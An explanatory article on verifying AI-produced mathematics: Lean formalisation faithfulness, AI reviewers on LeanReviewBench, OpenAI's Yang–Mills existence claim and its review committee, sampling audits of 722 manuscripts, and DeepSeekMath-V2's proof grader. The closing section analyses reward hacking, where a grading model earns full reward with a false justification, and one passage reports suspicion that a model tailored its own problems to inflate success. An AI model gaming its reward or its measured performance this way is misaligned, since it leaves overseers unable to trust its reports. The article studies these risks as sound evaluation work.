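Some hypotheses can't be tested this way because they are general theorems, which an example can't confirm. *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) accompanies a geometry proof with a partial Lean formalisation that assumes up to 17 results from the literature. If the Lean version of one of those results were false, the formal theorem could be vacuous, so a reader has to compare each assumption with its source.

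Another approach is to have two people or systems formalise the same notion independently and then try to prove that their definitions agree. For example, one might define a composite number as a whole number with a divisor other than 1 and itself, and the other as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The proof fails at 0, which is divisible by 2 but is not a product of two such numbers, a case both may have overlooked. The method misses errors that both make, which could be common if two language models learned from the same textbooks.

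It's important to compare definitions here as well as finished theorems. Any two proved statements are logically equivalent, so a proof of their equivalence doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Cârstea and Oksanen mention a Lean argument, published on 3 November, that relates OpenAI's and Anthropic's formalisations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. (According to this hypothesis, deciding whether a formula with three literals per clause has a solution takes exponential time.) Cârstea and Oksanen describe the formalisations only as related, so the implication may hold in just one direction.

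### How well AI reviewers do

LeanReviewBench measures how well language models judge whether a formal statement is faithful to an informal claim. Qiu and colleagues searched the development history of 18 Lean projects for signs that someone had corrected a statement. They recovered versions from before and after many of these changes, which gave them 197 test cases, 87 faithful and 110 unfaithful. In each case the model receives the informal claim, the formal statement and every project definition the statement depends on, but no proofs. It must answer "aligned" or "misaligned".

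GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate of the six models, at 82.7%. Answering "misaligned" every time would score 56%. The published rates imply that it missed 21 of the 110 unfaithful statements and rejected 12 of the 86 faithful ones for which it gave a usable answer. With a longer prompt that asks for a structured comparison, it missed only 8 of 109 unfaithful statements but rejected 39 of 85 faithful ones. The longer prompt is probably better for choosing which statements a person should check, since a false alarm takes some reading time and a missed error may go unnoticed for years.

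The reliability of a verdict also depends on how common unfaithful statements are. If one statement in twenty were unfaithful and the model's error rates with the shorter prompt stayed the same, about three-quarters of its rejections would be false alarms, but only about 1% of the statements it accepted would be unfaithful.

These figures have three limitations. GPT-6 Astra wrote the reference answers, and a person reviewed only the cases where it was unsure, so an error that both OpenAI models tend to make would count as a correct answer. The benchmark leaves out several repositories from OpenAI and Anthropic because they have no traceable development history, so the scores may not apply to releases like the one in August. The people and systems that wrote the statements were trying to get them right, so the error rates don't apply to a prover trying to fool the reviewer.

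A correct verdict can also have a bad explanation. In one case, the original theorem was about a finite integral domain, a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, but the Lean version also allowed systems without subtraction. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly rejected the Lean version for another reason, but its explanation included the false claim that this difference was harmless because every such finite system could be made into a field. The set {0, 1} with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication meets the Lean conditions, but 1 + x is always 1, so nothing can be added to 1 to give 0, as a field requires. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the model's 101 correct rejections with the longer prompt and found that 92 gave reasons consistent with the reference answer.

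### The unit distance proof of May 2026

OpenAI's earlier breakthrough reached mathematicians in a different way. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements with more such pairs than expected, by a factor that grows like a power of n.

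Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument the same day in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The proof and a further overview take up about four pages, and most of the rest is individual reflections by the paper's nine authors. Kallel and El Louadi count only five authors and present the same-day digest as a sign of how quickly the community reached a verdict. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI published experts' comments along with the result, so some of those experts must have seen the proof earlier.

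The nine mathematicians reconstructed the proof by working through the argument and rewriting it, which takes far more expert time than reading a formal statement. This gave readers a proof they could follow and reuse. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the work, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

Alon and colleagues also traced the main ideas to earlier work by other mathematicians. A Lean check doesn't cover attribution. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's sphere-packing proof from August relied on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper but presented it as original.

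Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different outcomes in May and August to the human readers. This is probably part of the explanation, but the unit distance problem is also much easier to state. It involves only points, distances and counting, so a Lean version would have left little room for dispute about its meaning. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean formalisation on 26 June, according to the blog post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. The Connes statement, by contrast, needs 22 special definitions, and few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to check them.

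Human mathematicians have since worked on some of the August results. Zhou's paper gives a disproof of Connes's conjecture that specialists can read in the ordinary way. OpenAI's third result was that there are non-sofic groups, which are groups that finite groups cannot approximate in a certain sense. Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* lists two papers with further examples, one from August and one from October.

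## The Yang–Mills existence proof: checking an existence theorem through its statement

The groups that refute Connes's conjecture are specific, so a sceptic can test them. OpenAI's existence claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, concerns an object that the proof obtains as a limit nobody can write down. A reader who hasn't mastered the proof knows only the object's properties stated in the theorem, so how much they learn about the object depends almost entirely on how strong that statement is.

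### What it means for a quantum field theory to exist

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. Their predictions agree extremely well with experiment but rely on approximations, and mathematicians want to know whether there is an exact theory being approximated. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem, officially described by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, is to prove that the theory exists and has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

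To prove that a quantum field theory exists, mathematicians list the properties, called axioms, that any such theory should have, and look for an object that has all of them. In a version by James Glimm and Jaffe, the object is a probability distribution over random fields in four-dimensional space, with time treated as a fourth direction of space. Two of the five axioms are technical conditions on smoothness and growth. A third requires that shifting or rotating space leaves the probabilities unchanged. A fourth requires that averaging over a long time gives the same result as averaging over the distribution.

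The remaining axiom, *reflection positivity*, lets us recover ordinary time and a quantum theory with sensible energies. Let K(t) be the correlation between a quantity now and the same quantity after time t. In a quantum theory, K(t) is a sum of terms w·e^(−Et), where E is an energy and the weight w is not negative, so K(0)K(2) is at least K(1)². For K(t) = e^(−t), the two sides are equal. For K(t) = e^(−t²), the left side is about 0.018 and the right side about 0.135, so no quantum theory has correlations that die out this way. A mass gap of size Δ means no energy lies strictly between 0 and Δ, so correlations, apart from a constant, die out at least as fast as e^(−Δt).

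None of these axioms refers to Yang–Mills theory. The simplest object that satisfies them is the *free field*, whose particles never affect one another. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that the free field in four dimensions satisfies all five. So there is already a machine-checked proof that a quantum field theory exists in four dimensions, but that theory does not describe the forces that hold a nucleus together.

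Peter Woit of Columbia University, a critic of OpenAI's claim, points out in *Formalization of QFT?* that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. He adds that the Glimm–Jaffe version covers only the simplest kind of field, not the gauge fields of Yang–Mills theory. Anyone who claims that Yang–Mills theory exists must therefore choose suitable axioms and show that the object they construct satisfies them and is a Yang–Mills theory.

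The usual approach starts by replacing space with a finite grid and putting a matrix on each edge, chosen from a group such as SU(2). The probability of a configuration depends on the product of the four matrices around each small square. On a finite grid, every average is an ordinary integral over finitely many variables, so the approximate theory exists. Reaching the exact theory requires two limits, in which the grid spacing shrinks to zero and the size of the box grows to infinity. Tadeusz Balaban worked on the first of these limits in the 1980s, and according to Mint, OpenAI's proof builds on his techniques. Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious showstoppers but was very complicated, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

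### Existence by compactness

The sequence −2, 3/2, −4/3, 5/4 and so on, whose nth term is (−1)^n (1 + 1/n), is bounded because every term lies between −2 and 2. By a classical theorem, every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. The proof repeatedly halves the interval, each time keeping a half that contains infinitely many terms. The intervals shrink to a point, which is the limit of some subsequence.

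This is existence by compactness. The proof works without specifying which half to keep, and if we know the sequence only through estimates, we may be unable to tell. Here we could keep either half at the first cut, because the even-numbered terms approach 1 and the odd-numbered terms approach −1. The theorem gives us one of these two limits but doesn't identify which.

We can still prove things about the limit. The squares of the terms approach 1, so any limit x satisfies x² = 1. But we can't prove that x is positive, because one of the limits is -1. Some properties that hold for every term can also fail for the limit. Every term of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is positive, but the limit is 0.

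Compactness makes it easy to obtain a limit from the grid. A Wilson loop is the average of the sum of the diagonal entries of the product of the matrices around a closed loop, divided by the size of the matrix. Its absolute value never exceeds 1. If the box stays fixed and the spacing is halved repeatedly, a loop on one grid is also a loop on every finer grid. Because the averages are bounded, there is a subsequence of grids along which the first loop's average converges. Within that subsequence there is another for the second loop, and so on through the whole countable list. Taking the first grid of the first subsequence, the second grid of the second and so on gives a single sequence along which every loop's average converges.

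That argument is short, but the object it produces is probably useless. Physicists expect each of these averages to shrink to zero as the grid gets finer, which would leave a theory in which every loop has the value 0. A useful limit requires rescaling the measured quantities as the grid changes. The rescaled quantities are no longer automatically bounded, and proving that they are bounded is much of the hard work.

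A nonzero limit can still be free. In a free theory, the basic field follows a bell curve, for which the average fourth power is three times the square of the average square. If you toss n coins, score +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and divide the total by √n, the average square is 1 and the average fourth power is 3 − 2/n. This differs from the bell-curve value of 3 for every n, but the difference vanishes in the limit. Woit notes that the same thing happens to the simplest interacting fields. Mathematicians have proved that in four or more dimensions their limit is always free, even though the fields on each grid interact.

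*SU(2) Yang-Mills* (2026) lists what a proof must establish about a limit before it counts as Yang–Mills theory, including full symmetry, states that aren't trivial and the right behaviour at short distances. It notes that positivity conditions carry over to the limit if all the correlations involved converge. Most of the other properties need their own proofs:

| Property | Does the limit inherit it from the grids? |
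|---|---|
| Reflection positivity | Yes, if the correlations converge |
| Symmetry under all rotations | No, because a grid allows only right-angle turns |
| Interaction | Not automatically, as the coin tosses show |
| Mass gap | Only if the gaps stay above one positive bound, in physical units |
| Uniqueness | No |

The mass gap shows that a theorem about grids may tell us little about the exact theory. The Lean library *lgt* contains a complete proof of a mass gap for a family of Yang–Mills theories on finite grids. The proof requires a parameter β to be small, which corresponds to a strong interaction, but β has to grow without limit to approach the exact theory in four dimensions.

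### OpenAI's claim and the committee that checked it

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of several quantum field theories in four dimensions. These included quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which describes quarks, and what OpenAI called a unified completion of the Standard Model. One subproblem was proving the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks. OpenAI said the model produced a written proof of that part on 9 September and that the Lean version was finished on 16 October.

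OpenAI published mathematical and computer science results that day. It left the release of the physics results to an outside group, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form and chair the group. He recruited Michael Douglas and Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. They had a 1,147-page written proof and the Lean code to assess.

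The committee started with the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described two comparisons in their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The first was between the definitions and statements in the Lean file and the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the second was between the formal and informal treatments.

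On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released the Lean code, which Mint reports is around a million lines long. It withheld the written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand". The committee could compare the main claims and definitions without following every argument, but its second comparison could hardly have ruled out the sort of mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found between OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs.

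The physicists relied on the kernel for the proof and checked the statement themselves, so they needed to know what the statement left out.

### A valid theorem that was too weak

In a later statement with the same title, dated 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write its own stronger tests, which the submission passed.

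Such a weakness is easy to miss, because an existence theorem conceals its object. Here are two Lean theorems about the equation x² = 1:

```lean
theorem weak : ∃ x : ℝ, x^2 = 1 := ⟨-1, by norm_num⟩
theorem strong : ∃ x : ℝ, x^2 = 1 ∧ 0 < x := ⟨1, by norm_num⟩
```

The kernel accepts both. Someone who uses `weak` in a later proof gets only a number x with x² = 1. They can't prove that this x is positive or that it is negative, even though the script uses −1. To establish a further property, someone has to go back to the construction and prove a stronger theorem about it. Passing a stronger test therefore provides evidence about the object beyond what the original theorem states.

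*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a project unconnected with OpenAI's proof, shows how weak a serious-looking statement can be. Its notes list the faults in its own version of the Yang–Mills problem. The file stores the gauge field and its curvature separately, although the field should determine the curvature. Its Lie algebra, which describes the symmetry of the field, has no bracket, and the bracket is what makes a Yang–Mills field act on itself. The symmetries of space and time can be any group. As a result, a two-dimensional toy model satisfies the existence statement.

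In its statement of 25 November, the committee refers readers to a public repository for the proofs and promises further assessments, but doesn't describe its tests. A good test has to exclude free theories, among other things.

Requiring that correlations break the bell-curve rule is not enough to show that a Yang–Mills theory has interactions, because a free field, which has none, could also pass this test. The physically meaningful quantities in Yang–Mills theory include squares of the field strength, and the square of a bell-curve variable already breaks the rule. For example, if X follows the standard bell curve and Y = X² − 1, the average of Y² is 2 and the average of Y⁴ is 60, whereas the rule would give 12.

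Short-distance behaviour is much more specific. In Yang–Mills theory with group SU(N), physicists calculate that the strength of the interaction at a small distance r is approximately

g²(r) ≈ 24π² / (11N ln(1/(rΛ)))

where Λ is a constant that sets the scale. The interaction fades as r shrinks, a property called asymptotic freedom, for which Gross shared the Nobel Prize. In a free theory g is zero at every distance. In a theory with n types of quark, 11N becomes 11N − 2n. A proof that the limit's correlations follow this formula would therefore exclude free theories and would also distinguish pure Yang–Mills theory from its closest relatives. Jaffe and Witten's description asks for agreement with such predictions.

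### Checking while the proof was secret

The committee takes the weak theorem as evidence that it was right to check the material before releasing it. It also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. It suggests releasing the material after a short, fixed delay, with an account of what the material establishes.

This is a good argument for checking a theorem before announcing it, but a weaker one for what happened, because OpenAI announced its result before the committee finished. From 26 October until 10 November, the public had the claim but not the formal statement, so outsiders could not check whether the theorem was too weak. Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians were concerned that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress.

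Within hours of the release on 10 November, other groups were using AI agents to turn the Lean code into readable explanations. Woit published his objection the next day. On 25 November the committee released the rest of the material, including the written proof, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew of. It said it would keep releasing material without waiting for physicists to discuss what the policy should be.

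### Woit's objection

Woit argues that the theorem doesn't solve the existence part of the prize problem, even if the kernel accepts its proof. Jaffe and Witten's description does not accept "weak-existence (compactness)" on its own as a solution to that part. A proof of this kind counts only if further arguments show that the limit has additional properties, "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". According to Woit, OpenAI has produced exactly the kind of existence proof that the description excludes, and has not separately proved the mass gap or anything comparable to it. He therefore calls the announcement, which described the result as part of the prize problem, extremely misleading.

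He had raised a related doubt in October, before anyone outside could see the theorem. He was unsure what it means for the theory to exist in infinite space if one doesn't know enough about it to tell whether it has a mass gap. The sequence with two limits suggests an answer. We can prove that a limit exists and that its square is 1 without knowing its sign. Proving existence in this way is coherent, but it leaves a lot open.

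Woit also thinks the committee mostly assessed whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. If so, it could have confirmed the translation without checking whether OpenAI's name for the theorem is accurate. But the committee's account of its stronger tests suggests that it did check this, at least for pure Yang–Mills theory.

The objection is stronger for the rest of the announcement. Woit notes that the supposed completion of the Standard Model uses the group SU(5) and has no Higgs field. The Higgs field gives mass to other particles, and without it nothing breaks the SU(5) symmetry down to the forces physicists observe. He also finds that the QCD material does not address the features physicists would most like to see, such as light pions and the confinement of quarks. The committee has endorsed neither result.

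### Does the official description rule the proof out?

A proof that uses compactness can still qualify, because the exclusion has an exception. The dispute is over what the exception requires. If the mass gap and the axioms are both compulsory, OpenAI's theorem does not qualify, since it doesn't prove a mass gap. Anyone who used compactness would then have to solve the whole problem to claim the existence part. If the mass gap and the axioms are only examples of the kind of property required, the axioms together with proofs of interaction and short-distance behaviour might be enough.

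The words "such as" favour the second reading, and Woit seems to allow for it when he mentions comparable properties. The purpose of the sentence probably favours it too. The sentence excludes limits about which the proof establishes little more than existence, like the one in which every Wilson loop is zero, and a limit that passes demanding tests is not of that kind. But the sentence does name the mass gap, and a reader could fairly conclude that Jaffe and Witten had something of that difficulty in mind.

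The committee's statements of 3 and 25 November don't mention the exclusion, but Jaffe signed both, and it is hard to believe that he had forgotten a sentence he helped to write. Mint quotes Witten calling the proof a "very important milestone" and reports the committee's judgement that the model has cleared the first of the problem's two hurdles. The two men's approval suggests that the description's own authors don't regard the limit as empty, but it isn't a ruling by the Clay Institute, which offers its prize for the whole problem.

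On the evidence so far, OpenAI has probably shown that at least one object exists with the properties the committee tested. Whether that settles the existence part depends on those properties, so the committee would do well to answer the objection by listing them beside the official requirements. Woit is right that the announcement should have been more careful. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the accompanying paper says it does not prove a mass gap or the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit.

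An existence theorem doesn't have to prove uniqueness. Either 7 or 13 is enough to show that 91 is composite. In physics, several limits can also be real. Below a certain temperature, a large model magnet whose edges all point up will point mostly up inside, and one whose edges all point down will point mostly down. A sequence of growing magnets whose edges alternate between all up and all down has two limits, and each describes a possible state of the magnet.

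But physicists speak of *the* Yang–Mills theory for a given group, with definite particle masses that they estimate by simulation on a grid. If there were several limits, the theorem's limit might not be the one that the simulations approach. The committee has also received several other submissions on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, and two constructions could pass all the same tests but describe different theories. To show that two constructions describe the same theory, someone would have to prove that the limit is unique or that the tested properties determine every correlation.

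## The 722 manuscripts of October 2026: auditing a collection by sample

A committee of five physicists checked OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Three weeks before announcing that proof, the company had released 722 other manuscripts at once, far too many for each to have its own committee. Readers can still learn something about the whole collection by checking a random sample, though less than they might hope.

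### The release and its corrections

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public GitHub repository, sorted into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced the manuscripts after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

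About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Information Age (2026) gives the number as 300, which matches 42% of 722 if each manuscript has one main result.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while a later article from Infobae credits outside experts.

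The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts in the same 372 families. In early December OpenAI added six more, totaling about 465 pages, which claim to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*). The accompanying Lean proof of the central claim uses a different argument from the one in the papers. Because the collection keeps changing, an auditor has to save a dated copy before drawing a sample.

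Other people have since written their own Lean proofs. Cârstea and Oksanen, who formalised a special case of OpenAI's Calderón theorem, list more than a dozen such projects. Joris Roos formalised an estimate for the trilinear Hilbert transform, and Juan Manfredi formalised the main estimate in a paper on infinity-harmonic functions. Ruiz Chen directed a formalisation of the two-dimensional area law, a theorem about quantum systems that had no Lean proof in the original release. Some projects extend what OpenAI had already formalised. For example, Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended its bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication from complex numbers to any field. Two more projects, oai-math-revised and MathVet, rerun Comparator on the released proofs or compare the formal statements with the manuscripts.

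### What sixty sound papers would show

Suppose an auditor picks 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random, and specialists check each one completely and find no errors. If 5% of the collection were flawed, the chance of such a clean sample would be about 0.95^60, or 4.6%. The chance is exactly 5% when the flawed share is 4.87%, which is about 35 papers. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 35 papers are flawed. (This treats the draws as independent. Since nobody would draw the same paper twice, the exact limit is slightly lower, at 33.)

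Dividing 3 by the number of papers checked is a quick way to get this limit. If the specialists found one flawed paper among the 60, the limit would rise to 7.7%, or about 55 papers. A sample of 300 with no flawed papers would lower the limit to five papers.

As with the Miller–Rabin test, the 95% applies to the procedure. If a collection had more flawed papers than the limit, a sample would come out clean less than one time in 20. The auditor should draw the sample only after OpenAI has fixed the text, because the random choice must also come after the prover has committed, as it does in that test.

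The audit doesn't establish that any particular one of the 662 unread papers is correct, so a mathematician who wants to use a theorem from one of them still has to check it. Sampling is also a poor way to find a rare error, as with the million-line proof in the first section. If only one of the 722 manuscripts were flawed, a sample of 60 would miss it 92% of the time.

Suppose the 300 results formalised in Lean belong to 300 different manuscripts, and someone has confirmed that their formal statements are faithful. An auditor who only wants to know whether the main theorems are true can then draw all 60 papers from the remaining 419. A clean sample would put an upper bound of about 20 on the number of false theorems.

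### What counts as a flawed paper

The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI referee, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, at least some of them on results from the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. An auditor would therefore count all eleven papers as flawed if any nontrivial mistake were an error, but none of them if only a false main conclusion were.

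The grading instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) are a reasonable compromise. A gap counts if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader can't fill it by standard methods. Typos and omitted routine algebra don't count.

A very strict standard would fail many papers by human mathematicians too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the field's leading journals. An AI audit found that the theorem as printed was false in seven of them because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

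### Errors with a common source

The three withdrawn papers failed together because they shared a construction, and other groups of manuscripts could fail the same way. For example, Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families with AI assistance and flagged three papers with counterexamples to the Baum–Connes conjecture and related claims. These three papers use the same basic construction, so a defect in it could affect them all.

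This clustering doesn't change the limit for 60 papers drawn individually at random. But specialists may save time by reading whole families, since the papers in a family need much of the same background. A family has about two papers on average, so 60 papers would come from about 30 families. If the papers in a family are either all sound or all flawed, the auditor has made only 30 independent draws, and the limit rises from 4.9% to 9.5%.

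Clustering also affects how much each specialist has to read. A specialist who checked one of the two dependent papers but trusted the borrowed construction could have passed the paper. A complete check has to cover every unverified result a paper relies on, including those in other manuscripts.

### Experts choose what they read

Mathematicians usually read papers that interest them. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his specialty, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him, Infobae reports. Xie chose families because their problems were prominent. Even if every paper chosen this way were correct, the 95% calculation wouldn't apply to the rest.

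The direction of the bias is unclear. Claims about famous problems may be more likely to be wrong because those problems are hard, or less likely because OpenAI checked them more carefully before release.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an expert review of 100 of the 14,274 claims that an AI system had accepted. Two of the 89 claims drawn at random were wrong, as were three of the other 11, which an AI judge had disputed. The error rate in the sample was 5%, but disputed claims were rare in the full collection. Weighting for this lowered the estimate to 3.2%, or about 450 wrong claims, with an uncertainty range of 95 to 963.

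The researchers could make that correction because they knew how they had chosen each claim, but nobody has comparable information about mathematicians browsing a repository. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first day make up 2.4% of the release. This percentage isn't an estimate of the error rate, because it covers only the problems found by then and some of the revisions were minor.

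### Errors that readers miss

If readers catch only some of the flawed papers, the auditor has to divide the limit by the share they catch. Planting known errors is one way to measure that share. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. A clean sample of 60 manuscripts would allow for up to about 50 flawed papers at the higher rate and 117 at the lower. These figures are only illustrative, since mathematicians reading proofs may do better or worse than AI reviewers of psychology papers.

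Adding more reviewers helps if they miss different things. All of Litvak's systems together caught 93 errors, and the seven that remained were all places where he had deleted information. But agreement among similar reviewers can be misleading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a draft in number theory in which twelve rounds of checks by AI systems found nothing, after which OSVerify found an error. (The next section covers models trained to grade proofs.)

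People also miss errors when they check their own work. The 50 formal statements in the *Annals* dataset had been manually reviewed before AI audits found formalisation mistakes in 11 of them. For the October manuscripts, an auditor could plant errors in copies of a few sound papers and mix these into the real sample. Without some measure of how many errors the checkers miss, it's hard to know how much to trust a clean result.

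### Checking the lemmas that support the most results

A random sample helps estimate how many papers are flawed, but a *dependency graph* is probably better for deciding what to check first. Each lemma or theorem is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the proof of the second uses the first. Following the arrows forward from a lemma gives every result that could fail if the lemma is false. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes using such graphs to find more errors in a fixed reviewing time, but has not tested whether they do.

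One rough way to rank lemmas is to multiply the chance that a lemma is wrong by the number of results that depend on it. A lemma with a 1% chance of error that supports 40 results puts 0.4 results at risk on average. A final argument with a 10% chance of error puts only 0.1 at risk if nothing else uses it. The lemma should come first unless it takes more than four times as long to check as the final argument.

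Xie's table of dependencies includes a real example. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in rational numbers, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof uses a second OpenAI manuscript, on the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture in number theory, and that manuscript relies on an unrefereed preprint by J. A. Thorne. Xie found no Lean proof for either manuscript. A specialist who read only the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem could approve every step and still accept a false theorem, so it makes sense to check the preprint first.

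A graph built only from citations would contain misleading arrows. According to Xie, the paper on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture uses another OpenAI manuscript only for an alternative proof, so its result could still hold if that manuscript failed. Park's format therefore records alternative proofs separately from premises that a proof needs together. Someone still has to find the dependencies that a manuscript doesn't cite.

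### Papers that readers give up on

Many mathematicians found the manuscripts hard to read. In Information Age, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In *« De la pure folie »*, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford says the release contains dozens of remarkable results.

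Poor writing can also bias a random sample. If specialists give up on five of the 60 papers and replace them with clearer ones, the sample no longer represents the collection, because unclear papers may be more likely to contain errors. The cautious approach is to count the five as flawed. Even if the other 55 are sound, the upper limit on the share of flawed papers then rises to about 17%, or 121 papers.

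OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and says it released them to enable further progress in mathematics. It consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that has not endorsed the results. OpenAI warned that unformalised results could contain errors, and has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the material. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks it should have started by releasing only the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have given specialists a more reliable place to start, but it would also have delayed outside work on the rest, such as the formalisation of the area law. Releasing everything with a public record of corrections seems defensible, though it leaves most of the checking to people who didn't ask for it.

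### The problems the model did not solve

OpenAI published the number of problems attempted but not the thousands that the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that open science requires publishing those too, according to the later Infobae article.

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, which isn't a success rate because a family may cover several problems, OpenAI released only results it considered significant enough, and some of the released proofs may be wrong.

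The failures also matter for judging the proofs that OpenAI published. Suppose the model correctly solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but false proof for 2% of the other 3,650. That would add 73 false proofs, so 17% of its claimed solutions would be wrong. If OpenAI listed the failures and the proofs it rejected before release, outsiders could start to estimate these rates.

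They would also need to know who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. The mathematicians suggested that the model poses its own problems, and OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. If the model could adjust a question until it could answer it, its success rate would be a poor guide to how well it does on problems that people choose.

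## DeepSeekMath-V2: a language model trained to grade proofs

More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts came without a Lean proof, and most written mathematics has no formal version. A program that could grade ordinary mathematical prose would save specialists much of the reading. The usual candidate is a *learned verifier*, a model trained to judge whether a proof is correct. Developers can measure its accuracy on proofs that experts have graded, but they can't guarantee that it will judge a new proof correctly.

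AI developers also want such graders for training. They have often taught models mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can compare with an answer key. But a wrong argument can lead to a correct answer, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. Many problems also ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often mark proofs with obvious flaws as valid. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained one language model both to write proofs and to grade them.

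### Scores and reasons

The team collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them, and experts scored a random sample as 1, 0.5 or 0. The claim that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6 can illustrate the scale.

- *Score 1, complete and rigorous:* At least one of the three numbers is even, and one is divisible by 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 6.
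- *Score 0.5, sound but with a minor error or omission:* The product is divisible by 2 and by 3, so it is divisible by 6.
- *Score 0, fatally flawed:* The products 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 are all divisible by 6, so the claim is true.

The verifier receives a problem and a proof, but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and predicts a score s′. Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned a high reward. If the experts gave the proof a score of s, the reward is

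R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 therefore earns half the reward.

This formula has a loophole because the reward doesn't depend on the list of faults. A verifier could give the third proof above the correct score of 0, falsely explain that 60 is not divisible by 6, and still earn the full reward.

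Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with *meta-verification*. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. This model checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its own score becomes a third factor in the reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_score is the term 1 − |s′ − s|. The false criticism of the third proof now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives it 0. On a set of proofs kept for validation, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, and the verifier had trained to satisfy it, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement.

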